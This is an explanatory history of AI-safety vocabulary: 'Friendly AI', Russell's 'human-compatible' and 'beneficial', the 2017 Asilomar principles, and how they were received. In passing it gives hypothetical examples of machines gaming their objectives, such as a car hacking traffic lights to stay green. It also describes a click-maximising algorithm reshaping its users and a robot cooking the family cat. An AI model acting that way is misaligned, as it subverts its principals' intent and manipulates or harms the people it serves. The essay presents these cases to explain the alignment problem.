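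The grant was about $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. He already had smaller sums from FLI, the Leverhulme Trust and the Pentagon's research agency, but most of that money was meant for other uses, and he did not plan to announce a centre without a large new grant. Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide one soon. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support for CHAI at more than $17.1 million by June 2022.

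Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, who had worked on assistance games, joined from Berkeley, as did Tom Griffiths, a psychologist and cognitive scientist. Selman, who had once found warnings about AI too alarmist, joined from Cornell with Joseph Halpern, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja joined from the University of Michigan. All except Griffiths were professors of computer science, so the centre had the mainstream researchers that Open Philanthropy wanted.

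The group's possible topics included how to learn from text and video what people value, and how a machine should pursue goals stated in words like "health" and "death", which have unclear boundaries and which its sensors cannot fully check. The group also considered studying how people's inconsistency and limited powers of calculation affect their values, whether values stay stable over a long time, and how to trade one person's interests against another's. Conflict between people was therefore on the list from the start, though the centre's name refers only to humans in general.

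Berkeley announced the centre on 29 August, in an article that CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) credits to Jeffrey Norris of Berkeley News. In it, Russell said that AI systems must remain under human control even if they become more capable than people. "This means we need cast-iron formal proofs, not just good intentions," he added. Russell did not mention the name "Friendly AI", and Yudkowsky had wanted guarantees too, so the remark does not show that Russell was criticizing the name.

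### Why "human-compatible"?

Russell is not known to have explained why he chose the name. He came closest in a 2020 podcast interview with Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, when he objected to commentators who believe that a sufficiently intelligent machine will naturally be good to people. He saw no reason why it should favour people over Antarctic krill or a species on the other side of the galaxy. He said that somebody has to design the machine so that more intelligence means a better result "for human beings specifically", and that this is what "human compatible" is about.

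This explains what the phrase refers to, but not why he preferred it to the alternatives. Yudkowsky could have explained "Friendly AI" the same way.

Another clue is in CHAI's mission statement, which says that "the meaning of beneficial depends on properties of humans", so the work has to include some social science. A computer scientist who had reached that conclusion might well want "human" in the name, especially if, like Russell, he hoped to recruit economists and philosophers. A further clue is Russell's remark about the term AGI, which he called "a little bit of a marketing term" in McKinsey's *Why we need to rethink the purpose of AI*. He said people use it to distinguish themselves from colleagues who, in their view, only work on narrow applications. "Friendly AI" also set a group apart, and Russell wanted every AI researcher to treat the problem as part of the job. But he was talking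 only about AGI, so we can only guess his opinion of "Friendly AI".

### How other people read the name

Solon (2016), in *The rise of robots*, said in the Guardian that the Berkeley centre would be building "people-pleasing AIs". A people-pleaser is usually someone who seeks approval, often by telling others what they want to hear. A machine like that would fail by Russell's standard, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky's machine that made people smile. The rest of the article was more exact. It gave Russell's example of a car that is instructed never to go through a red light and hacks the traffic signals so that they are all green, obeying the instruction in a way nobody intended.

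*Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (Khan, 2016), a report for the Los Angeles Times, introduced two new centres, CHAI and one at the University of Southern California. At the second, a computer scientist and a social work researcher planned to use existing AI on problems such as the spread of HIV among homeless young people. Khan saw that the centres had very different purposes and called their outlooks "perpendicular", but someone who saw only their names could easily have thought both were about charitable uses of AI. Russell told Khan that he wanted to design systems "so that you are guaranteed to be happy with the outcomes", which makes Solon's "people-pleasing" seem less far-fetched.

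Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* placed Berkeley among the institutions trying to stop "malevolent artificial intelligence" from destroying humanity. In the Guardian that same week, Russell had denied that the risk came from machines turning malevolent, saying, "The problem isn't consciousness, but competence."

The old name also survived in one description of the new centre. A short entry on LessWrong gives CHAI's "stated objective" as preventing people from building "unfriendly AI", though CHAI's mission statement does not use the word "unfriendly". Whoever wrote the entry put the mission in terms LessWrong readers already knew, which suggests the writer saw the new name as another label for a familiar project.

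Russell varied his own words almost as much. He talked to the university's news service about control and proof. In a statement to FLI, published in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), he quoted Bostrom on "the essential task of our age" and said his group's work was suggesting what "safe AI systems" might look like. Few newspaper readers would have recognised the quotation, but many of FLI's readers probably did. "Human-compatible" was vague enough to fit all of this, and Solon and Khan both reported it without treating it as odd.

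### The book

*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) brought the centre's name to general readers. Its subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, uses Bostrom's word "control". The title is much gentler than Russell's definition of the problem as "retaining absolute power over machines that are more powerful than us".

He wrote for general readers but hoped to persuade AI specialists as well. He argued that AI researchers had from the beginning called a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve its own objectives. He proposed calling a machine beneficial to the extent that its actions could be expected to achieve *our* objectives. His three principles make the machine uncertain about our objectives because it can't look them up the way it can look up an objective that a programmer has given it.

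Russell was more cautious about proof than he had been at the launch. He titled a chapter "Provably Beneficial AI" but called the phrase "an aspiration rather than a promise". In the proofs he assumed that people are rational, which he compared to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid. Real beams bend, but the engineer can work out whether they bend enough to matter. Russell conceded that his own assumption was probably much worse, because people are not even close to rational.

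In the book, Russell also explains one of his word choices first-hand, which is rare in this history. In April 2016 Adam Elkus had asked in Slate what gave "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientists such as Russell" the right to decide how machines encode human values. Russell thought the misunderstanding came partly from the word "values", which in ordinary English means moral principles but in economics means roughly how desirable something is, "from pizza to paradise". So he wrote "preferences" in his principles instead, because it "seems to steer clear of judgmental preconceptions about morality". This confirms a reason that readers of his shorter statements of the principles could only guess. It also shows that he would drop a word when people kept misreading it, though he was discussing "values", not "Friendly".

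His position may have changed along with the word. At the launch in 2016 he said that in working out what robots should optimise, "we are making explicit the idealization of ourselves as humans". By 2019 he insisted that the machine would try to satisfy each person's own preferences rather than adopt a single ideal set.

Russell gave Yudkowsky some credit in an endnote, where most readers would not see it. He wrote that Yudkowsky's idea of humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" has "the same general flavor" as Russell's own first principle. The index has entries for Bostrom and Slate Star Codex but none for Yudkowsky or Friendly AI. This is weak evidence of Russell's intentions, because publishers often hire someone else to compile the index.

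### A respectable book

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, valued the book partly because a leading scientist had written it. He also tried to work out how Russell had made the danger "not sound weird". He could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along, but he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "unabashedly a weird book". He found that Russell included the strange scenarios but began with things readers knew from the news, such as biased algorithms and self-driving cars. Russell explained their faults as the result of giving a machine the wrong goal, then argued that a far more capable machine would have the same fault. Russell's usual example of a superintelligence is a household robot that buys food and books appointments.

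Alexander thought that this had made the book less accurate. Russell, for example, blames social-media algorithms for contributing to "the resurgence of fascism". He argues that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks does best by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict, and that people with extreme views are more predictable. Alexander cited a study that found social media use did not increase support for right-wing populism. He granted that Russell knew of most such objections, but thought that only a careful reader would notice this. If so, the book seems sensible partly because it builds on fears that newspapers had already spread, including some that are poorly supported.

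Russell cites Alexander's blog in the book, so Alexander was not a detached reviewer. But Bayesian Investor's *Human Compatible* (2020), another blog review, also opens with Russell's standing, crediting him with "a good deal more of the relevant prestige" than any earlier author on the subject. The title suited a respectable book, but a little-known author could not have made the subject respectable just by choosing that title.

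### Three editions of a textbook

Russell certainly knew the name "Friendly AI" when he passed it over, because he and Norvig had described it in their textbook. The third edition, published at the end of 2009 but dated 2010, mentions it twice. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes the opening chapter, where they wrote that "guaranteeing that what we create is really Friendly AI is also a concern" and referred readers to chapter 26.

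MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) reprints much of that later discussion. Russell and Norvig list six risks of AI and give the first five, such as unemployment and too much leisure, a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages. One of their examples is a machine whose goal is to minimise human suffering, and whose best plan is to kill everyone as soon as possible because people always find some way to suffer.

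They then summarise Yudkowsky's proposal that designers should build in friendliness, which they gloss as "a desire not to harm humans", from the start, but should also expect their designs to be flawed and the machine to change as it learns. A fixed goal would not work, they write, because a very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote away from women. But a machine that revises its own morals is dangerous too. It might read that people think it acceptable to kill insects because insect brains are primitive, and apply the same reasoning to people.

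This was a fair and serious account of an idea from outside the universities. MIRI, which counted 1,200 universities that used the book, was delighted with the "mainstream academic exposure". But Russell and Norvig were reporting somebody else's proposal, near the end of a very long book. In *Human Compatible*, Russell recalled that by the third edition many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers".

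In the fourth edition of their textbook, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig made the subject part of their definition of the field. In the first chapter, which has a section called "Beneficial Machines", they criticise the usual approach of having a machine pursue a fixed objective. Later chapters cover the off switch and assistance games as ordinary topics in decision theory and game theory.

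| Edition | Place of the subject | How Russell and Norvig present it |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1995 | A closing section, "What If We Do Succeed?" | Good and bad outcomes are possible, with no firm conclusion |
| Third, 2010 | A remark in chapter 1 and several pages in chapter 26 | A risk to consider, with Friendly AI as Yudkowsky's proposal |
| Fourth, 2020 | The first chapter, with technical material later on | A fault in the usual definition of AI, with beneficial machines as the aim |

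A student could easily have finished a course that used the third edition without reaching chapter 26, but the fourth edition introduces the problem in the first chapter, before any algorithms. This change is probably the most effective thing Russell did to make the problem ordinary, and he and Norvig used the word "beneficial" for it, not "human-compatible". The change shows what Russell and Norvig thought AI should be, but not that their colleagues agreed or that teachers assigned those pages.

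Russell still held much the same view in August 2026, when the magazine Air Mail reported his opinion that the biggest challenge of AI lies in how people think about machines. According to the article, he had argued since the 1990s that a fairly simple change of approach would make AI safer, and "no one much listened" until ChatGPT arrived. The 1990s is too early, because Russell wrote that his 1995 textbook reached no firm conclusion and that he became convinced of the problem's importance by 2013. He did come up with inverse reinforcement learning in the 1990s, but he was trying to work out what flies and cockroaches optimise when they move.

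### Would a compatible machine do less than a friendly one?

In ordinary use, things are compatible if they work together, as a charger does with a phone, and people are compatible if they get along. On that reading, a human-compatible machine has to fit in with people but does not have to like them, as a friendly one would. An archived Wikipedia article, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, warns readers that "Friendly" is a technical term and does not mean friendly in the colloquial sense. "Compatible" needs no such warning because it does not suggest feelings. The article also quotes Bostrom's phrase "human friendly", which shares the word "human" with Russell's term but still suggests feelings.

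The difference mostly disappears when one compares what the two men wanted. Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean "benevolent" and did not ask for affection. Russell's standard was at least as demanding. In *Human Compatible*, he calls his ideal machine "purely altruistic" and writes that it would place no value on its own existence except as a means of helping people, which is true of hardly any human friend. A machine that did nothing would be compatible with people in the ordinary sense, but it would fail Russell's first principle, which requires it to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.

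Russell's goal was close to Yudkowsky's, although Russell would have the machine serve the preferences people actually have, while Yudkowsky wanted it to serve the wishes they would have if they knew more. Russell asks readers to imagine watching two films, each showing a possible future life in full detail, and defines their preference as the film they would choose. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette today but, after watching both films, would choose the life without lung cancer. By Russell's definition she prefers that life, which is close to what she would want if she knew more. The main remaining difference is that Yudkowsky looked for wishes on which humankind would agree, whereas Russell proposed a separate model of each person's preferences, billions in all.

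"Compatible" has its own weakness, because two things can become compatible if either one changes. The title of a favourable review, *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?*, plays on this by applying the phrase to people. The social-media algorithm in Russell's book achieves a kind of compatibility by changing its users until they suit it, and Russell told Carroll that future machines might do the same. "Human-compatible" can also be read like "IBM-compatible", a label for computers that other companies built to match IBM's. On that reading, people set the standard and the machine has to meet it. Russell evidently meant this, but the word alone does not rule out changing people to suit the machine.

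### Which humans?

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, raised a different difficulty in an essay called "The Babelian Tower of AI Alignment". He argued that nobody can align AI with human values because people have never agreed on what those values are. Russell replied, in an exchange that Gardels published, that nobody he knew in alignment research believed in "a single universal set of human 'values'" to put into a machine. Changing the word in 2019 had not ended the misunderstanding, and Russell sent Gardels the passage from his book about "values" and "preferences", in which he says that he only wants machines to "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race".

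Russell also argued that disagreement is easier to handle than Gardels thought. Suppose a machine adds up everyone's utilities, meaning how much each person likes an outcome, and picks the action with the highest total. If its choice affects only people in China, Americans' utilities stay the same whatever it does, so only Chinese preferences influence the choice. If the choice affects both groups, the machine has to make a trade-off, but Russell pointed out that the UN, a company or God would have to make one too.

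This is a good answer to the charge that such a machine must impose one way of life on everyone. It works less well with Russell's definition of preferences, which covers everything a person might care about. Many people in America and China care what happens in the other country. If those concerns count, very few actions affect only one group, and the machine nearly always has to make trade-offs.

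Russell then considered a religious belief that requires killing someone. He wrote that the victim's right to life would outweigh the belief "every time", and that this puts an upper limit on how much weight such a belief can have. But adding up gains and losses doesn't guarantee that result. If the victim's death counts as a loss of 500,000 and each believer gains 1, the total with 100,000 believers is −400,000 and the machine protects the victim. With a million believers it is +500,000 and the machine allows the killing. Lowering the limit on each believer's gain only raises the number of believers needed to outweigh the death. To protect the victim every time, the programmer has to give such preferences no weight or treat some rights as absolute.

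Most people would welcome either rule, but each is a moral judgement that the machine did not learn by adding up preferences. Adding them up is itself a moral theory, utilitarianism, which many people reject. People disagree about how to combine preferences as well as about the preferences themselves, so Gardels was partly right about the difficulty, though wrong about what Russell wanted to put into machines. The name "human-compatible" doesn't reflect this difficulty, and neither do "friendly" and "beneficial".

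### And animals?

The word "human" leaves out every other species, and Russell did this deliberately. In *Human Compatible*, he writes that his machine will benefit people "rather than, say, cockroaches", and that no one can avoid choosing whom a machine should benefit. He thought it worth debating whether the machine should also consider animals' preferences, but doubted that the answer would make much difference to AI research. People already care about animals to some extent, so a machine that serves people will take animals into account. He argued that asking for more means asking people to build machines that care more about animals than people do, which he called "a difficult position to sustain".

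He added in an endnote that giving every animal the same weight as a person would be catastrophic, because Antarctic krill outnumber people by fifty thousand to one. Even if one krill counted only a fifty-thousandth as much as one person, all the krill together would count as much as all of humanity. This is a strong argument against equal weights, but it doesn't apply to someone who would give a small weight to animals that can clearly suffer, such as pigs, and none to krill.

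Another example in the book shows how far Russell's arrangement would protect animals. A robot looking after hungry children finds the refrigerator empty and cooks the family's cat, because it understands the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. A robot that had learned the family's preferences would spare the cat because the family loves it. A stray that nobody knows about would have less protection, and a chicken would be protected only as far as people care about chickens in general. Russell still expected animals to fare somewhat better, because people often harm them through short-sighted decisions that are bad for people too. He also wrote that machines would adapt if people came to care more about animals.

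The textbook's example of a machine from 1800 makes the objection clearer. If that machine had followed Russell's principles, it would have counted enslaved people's preferences directly, whatever slave owners thought of them, but a horse's suffering only as far as people minded it. Someone who thinks an animal's pain matters in itself will see this as the same kind of mistake that slave owners made. Russell would presumably reply that people have to decide what machines are for, and that they can't build in a concern they don't have. This explains why the machine would treat animals no better than people want it to, but it doesn't show that this is good enough.

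Russell put the restriction to humans in the name "human-compatible". Yudkowsky also defined a Friendly AI by its benefit to humans and humanity, but a reader could not tell that from the word "Friendly".

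## The 2017 Asilomar conference and its principles

From 5 to 8 January 2017, FLI held a second conference, which it called "Beneficial AI 2017", at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. The 2015 letter had asked people to support a general aim, and FLI now tried to find out how far people who shared that aim could agree on particulars. The conference produced a list of 23 principles.

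### Why Asilomar mattered

Asilomar, where the AAAI panel met in 2009, is famous for an earlier meeting of biologists. Blue and Hogan (2024) retell the story in *Getting democracy wrong*, an article in the Journal of Digital Social Research. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues at Stanford proposed putting genetic material from a monkey virus into a virus that infects a common gut bacterium. Other scientists worried about the hazards. In 1974 a committee under Berg asked researchers to stop work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they understood the dangers better. In February 1975, 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar to decide how the work could resume. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain the new organisms, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations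 into guidelines for the research it funded.

Scientists have cited the 1975 meeting ever since as proof that researchers can deal responsibly with the dangers of their own work. Berg thought it had succeeded because the participants kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. FLI's account of how it made its principles doesn't mention that meeting, so its reason for choosing the site is unclear, but most of its guests must have noticed the parallel.

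### The guests and the program

*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists more than 150 participants. All seven members of the scientific committee had also helped plan the San Juan meeting. The conference followed a workshop for researchers with FLI grants. It covered economics on Friday, human-level AI and superintelligence on Saturday, and law, policy and ethics on Sunday. Russell gave his talk on provably beneficial AI on the first morning.

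The 2015 program mentioned "friendly AI" once, in its session on superintelligence. For the equivalent session in 2017, the organisers asked what outcomes were likely and how to make a good one more probable. The word "friendly" no longer appeared in the program. Yudkowsky still took part, on a workshop panel about what could go wrong with AGI. Ord and Shulman, who had both complained about his term in 2014, also attended. The closest thing to the old name was the pun "FrieNDA", for a friendly non-disclosure agreement that FLI asked people to honour. FLI posted talks only with the speakers' approval.

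Scott Alexander, the blogger who later reviewed Russell's book, also attended, and in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) he called the conference partly "a coming-out party for AI safety research". One speaker described a postdoctoral researcher who had studied the subject in secret for fear of his professor, and later learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. Alexander thought the organisers had cleverly placed an afternoon on superintelligence among talks on weapons, biased algorithms and jobs, so that sceptics could say they had come for the other sessions.

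### How FLI made the list

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers drafted the principles. They first read reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. They then looked for overlaps and condensed the views into a set of principles. Before the conference, participants suggested improvements and additions in a survey, and the organisers revised the list heavily.

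At Asilomar, small groups discussed the revised list. They added several principles, improved others and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then surveyed all participants on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of them supported. FLI's account doesn't give the number of candidates, so it is unclear how many the vote eliminated.

The 90% threshold ensured broad support for each principle, but it did not ensure that anyone at the conference supported all 23. If 100 people voted and each principle received ten rejections, the 230 rejections would be enough for every voter to have rejected at least two principles.

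The threshold also favours cautious wording. If about 155 people voted, sixteen could block a principle. A proposal to tax AI companies and distribute the money would probably have had sixteen opponents, but the principle that people should share AI's prosperity "broadly" gave them little to oppose. Alexander called most of the candidates "generic platitudes" and found it hilarious to watch brilliant people debate them. His own table was calm, but his girlfriend told him that people at other tables had nearly come to blows. He also thought the conference had convinced everyone that they all agreed on the value of alignment research, whether or not they did.

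FLI then invited outsiders to sign the principles. CSER (2017) reported more than 1,500 signatures by 31 January. An early count by Gizmodo found nearly 2,300, including 880 (about 38%) from AI and robotics researchers. The text of a later resolution, in CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023), lists 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others, for a total of 5,720. That was about half as many as signed the 2015 letter, and the researchers' share had fallen to 31%.

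### "Not undirected intelligence"

The first principle in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) is that AI research should create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The contrast is odd because "beneficial" is not the opposite of "undirected". Blue and Hogan objected that something undirected can be beneficial and that something controlled can do harm. A researcher who studies image recognition out of curiosity may help doctors find tumours, while a weapons program with a clear direction can do harm.

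The wording makes more sense as a criticism of a habit. "Undirected" probably refers to the neutrality about purpose that the 2015 letter noted in most AI techniques. *Research for Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2017) explains the principle with Russell's comparison between AI researchers and civil engineers. The psychologist Joshua Greene told Conn that people who help make such powerful tools can't claim to be neutral. If they leave the consequences to others, he said, the tools will make powerful people more powerful.

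Other people she interviewed agreed with the aim but disagreed about the word "beneficial." Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had been at Asilomar, said that it means different things to different people and that "it's rare that you could benefit everybody." He wanted the word defined before anyone used it. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative for the engineering association IEEE, loved the word because he thought using it would force people to define it, and then to say who would benefit and what they were putting first. The other 22 principles give some examples of benefits but no definition, so Havens's hope depended on what people did afterwards.

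Susan Craw, an AI researcher in Scotland, suggested asking for beneficial research instead, because that was better defined. Her version would also have been easier to apply, since a funder can judge a project more easily than the future products of a whole field.

### Friendly AI's concerns under other names

None of the 23 principles contains the word "Friendly", but three of them resemble things Yudkowsky had written between 2001 and 2004.

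| Yudkowsky's idea | Asilomar principle | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A machine must want good outcomes and go on wanting them | 10: highly autonomous systems should reliably follow human values for as long as they operate | No method for working out what people value |
| Safeguards must still work once the machine has improved itself | 22: systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves need strict safety and control measures | Leaves room for outside restraint, on which Yudkowsky did not want to rely |
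| The machine should act on wishes humankind would share if people knew more | 23: people should develop superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and for all humanity | Refers to ideals people share, without asking what they would want if they knew more |

The resemblance doesn't prove that the drafters took these ideas from Yudkowsky. Principle 23 is even closer to the principle Bostrom had proposed in San Juan, and FLI's account does not name the drafters. But a reader who knew *Creating Friendly AI* would have recognised the concerns, and Yudkowsky signed the list.

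The Asilomar drafters used several replacements for "Friendly", each for a different thing, whereas Muehlhauser had looked for one name to cover everything. They used "beneficial" for the purpose of research, "align" for the relation between a machine's goals and human values, and "safety" for standards and precautions. "Human control" is the title of a principle about who decides when to delegate a decision to a machine, and "compatible" appears in a principle about human dignity, rights and cultural diversity.

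### One list for near and distant dangers

FLI put five principles under research, thirteen under ethics and values, and five under longer-term issues. People who cared about computers in the courts and people who feared self-improving machines signed the same document, which has one principle on explaining judicial decisions and another on machines that improve themselves. Value alignment, the principle closest to MIRI's work, is under ethics and values, along with privacy and liberty.

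That placement made it easier to read the principle as applying to the present. In an interview for FLI, Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, called value alignment the principle "closest to my heart" but wanted it to cover systems that help a person who makes the final decision. Anca Dragan, Russell's colleague at Berkeley, gave the more familiar explanation that robots will optimise whatever people tell them to.

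Two other signatories disagreed more sharply about principle 19, which advises against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, took the principle to mean that people should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that.

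Neither reading quite matches the words, because a person can decline to assume a limit without predicting that AI will soon exceed human abilities, as Weld feared readers would, or planning for the maximum, as Yampolskiy advised. Both men signed, which shows that they accepted the sentence, but not that they agreed on what researchers should do next.

### Who benefits, who judges and who enforces

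Under principle 14, AI should benefit "as many people as possible", but principles 15 and 23 refer to benefiting all of humanity. A technology that makes nine people in ten better off and puts the tenth out of work might meet the first description but not the second. In the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Craw Interview*, Craw read principle 14 as applying to AI technologies as a whole. On her reading, a program that helps only a few people is acceptable if other programs help the rest, so nobody could use the principle to reject an individual product.

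The drafters also did not appoint anyone to judge whether AI is beneficial. They mention a "competent human authority" only for checking the explanations of systems used in court. Elsewhere, people have to judge for themselves. Principle 21, for example, requires planning for risks in proportion to their "expected impact", which usually means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Someone who puts the chance of a given catastrophe at one in ten will calculate an impact 100,000 times as large as someone who puts it at one in a million. The first might spend heavily on precautions and the second almost nothing, and both could sincerely claim to comply.

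The principles also lack enforcement. Only three contain the word "must", and none of those carries a penalty. Under principle 6, developers should be able to verify that a system is safe "where applicable and feasible", but they decide what is feasible. Craw saw the same difficulty in principle 5, on cooperating to avoid cutting corners. She said that companies racing to release a product would find it hard to cooperate, and that cooperation would be hard to police unless they accepted the principle. The companies with the strongest reason to cut corners are also the least likely to accept it voluntarily.

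### The critics

In *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI*, published in the Guardian on 1 February, Stilgoe and Maynard (2017) called the principles "good stuff" but "all rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning things that nobody would oppose. Critics could have said the same of the 2015 letter, but this time one of them, Andrew Maynard, had attended the meeting.

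Blue and Hogan were more concerned with who had written the principles. They regarded the 1975 meeting as a bad model because it let the people who develop a technology decide which of its problems counted and left the public and regulators to react. Jack Stilgoe similarly writes in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the researchers whom the 1975 guidelines would govern had set the agenda. Many of the organisers attended a follow-up meeting in 2000, where the participants concluded that the 1975 format no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had become so powerful.

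Blue and Hogan consider FLI's version even worse. They argue that it promoted longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority, and distracted from harms AI was already causing. They also argue that it excluded the public and strengthened the industry's control over regulation. To support the last point, they quote Berg, who warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, it will "simply be too late" for publicly funded scientists to work out regulation with the public.

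The point about industry is the best supported. Three of the seven members of the scientific committee had posts at Microsoft, Google or IBM, and Musk, one of the sponsors, also backed OpenAI. Companies had much more influence on the text than the people their products would affect, although this doesn't show that the companies dictated it.

The complaint about distant dangers is exaggerated. Superintelligence took up one afternoon of the conference, less time than economics, law and ethics, though Blue and Hogan write that the conference focused on existential risks and "doomsday speculations". They also put attendance at over 1,000, when FLI's list has about 150 people, and name Meredith Whittaker among the absent critics, though she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, another critic of the industry, spoke on a panel about law. But several others they name, including Timnit Gebru,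 Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble, are missing from FLI's list.

Inviting them would have made the meeting more varied but would not have given the public a say. FLI opened a web page, *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, where anyone could comment, but the participants had already voted on the wording. In November 2017, it also had Stilgoe and Maynard on its podcast, in the episode *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe*, to discuss how the public could have a say, among other topics.

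The format is still in use despite these objections. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) explains that the conference's secretariat then adopted principles based on what the experts had said.

In 2019, Daniel Greene and his colleagues Hoffmann and Stark made a broader criticism of documents like FLI's in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*. They analysed seven statements on AI ethics, including those of OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies, but not the Asilomar principles. They sorted passages by theme to find out what the statements' writers took for granted, and found that these writers generally treated AI's arrival as inevitable and its ethical problems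 as work for experts. The writers examined design decisions closely but business decisions hardly at all, and their remedy was nearly always to build better systems. Only the Toronto Declaration, by human rights groups, came near to suggesting that a company might not build a system, and even it only advised companies to "consider not deploying" one that was too risky.

FLI's list mostly fits this description. According to its introduction, AI's continued development under the principles "will offer amazing opportunities". The list is a little more restrained than the seven statements, since under it people may choose whether to delegate decisions to machines at all, and should develop superintelligence only under certain conditions. But the drafters did not rule out any particular kind of system. They opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, but a country could build such weapons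 without entering an arms race.

### The organisers' answer

FLI meant the principles to start discussion and had never promised a code that would settle such questions. It said the purpose of the conference was to find the AI community's shared vision, "should it exist". According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the groups looked for basic principles "we could all agree on", and the organisers hoped the list would lead to "vigorous discussion" and provide goals to aspire to. When Craw wondered whether 23 principles were too many, her interviewer replied that FLI saw them as "a starting point". Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who signed the list, called it "a work in progress".

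Lin similarly explained why the task was difficult. Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying that the participants were trying to set standards for a field with "no cohesive identity". The biologists in 1975 had one technique to discuss and a fairly clear idea of what a laboratory accident would be. The guests in 2017 included economists, lawyers, roboticists and philosophers, and they discussed topics ranging from privacy to the future of life on Earth.

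This is a good answer to Stilgoe and Maynard, since statements that 90% of such a group will accept are likely to be bland. It is a weaker answer to Blue and Hogan, because FLI had chosen the people whose shared vision it was looking for. FLI now also claims more for the list, calling it one of the most influential sets of principles for governing AI. People can reasonably expect rules for governing a technology to be more precise than the opening of a discussion.

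### California adopts the principles

In April 2018, California State Assembly member Kevin Kiley introduced a resolution to endorse the principles. He told Techwire that "leading AI researchers" had created them, that the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple had signed them, and that Musk and Hawking had endorsed them. The prominent names FLI had gathered were thus part of his case to other politicians. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) lists 73 sponsors. The Assembly passed the resolution in June and the Senate on 30 August, with no votes against it.

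The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) recites the whole list and expresses support for it as "guiding values" for AI and related policy. Its only instruction is for the chief clerk to send copies to Kiley. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called the vote historic but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations". Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, welcomed a step towards "beneficial AI". The legislators' own text, apart from the recited principles, refers instead to "responsible development".

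Two more resolutions followed in 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political subject. The first, whose text is in CalMatters (2023), cited the principles in urging the federal government to halt the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. It never got out of committee. The second repeated Kiley's resolution almost word for word. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0, but it did not get past a Senate committee.

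*23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that second resolution, shows how freely people could interpret the list. The analyst wrote that the principles were meant to put people's well-being ahead of corporate profits and to encourage uses of AI that benefit the environment. The principles mention neither profits nor the environment. The analyst also wrote that the resolution did not specifically address the threat of human extinction, although principle 21 names "existential risks".

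The same analysis lists bills that would have had practical effects, including one to create a state office for AI and another to regulate automated decision tools. Both had stalled in appropriations committees by the time the Assembly unanimously endorsed the principles.

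## Who kept the word "beneficial" after 2017, and who moved on

Companies used the word "beneficial" most consistently after Asilomar. OpenAI had promised to benefit humanity a year before the conference and was still promising it in 2026. FLI organised one more conference under the name, then used other terms when it began to campaign against the companies. Researchers mostly wrote about "alignment".

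### OpenAI's promise to humanity

On 11 December 2015, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and their colleagues announced OpenAI as a non-profit research company, with Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. Conn reposted their statement on FLI's website the same day (*OpenAI Announced*, 2015). The founders wanted to advance AI "in the way that is most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make money. They also wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's wills, distributed as widely as was safe. These aims can conflict, because what one person wants may be bad for everybody else.

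Some writers went back to older words. MIT Technology Review used "kinder" in its headline, *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), and Future Timeline's blog post *OpenAI* (2015) described OpenAI's aim as "friendly" AI. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015) quoted Patrick Lin, the philosopher who later wanted FLI to define "beneficial". He asked who would define the good outcome that OpenAI promised, and pointed out that things could still go wrong without a profit motive.

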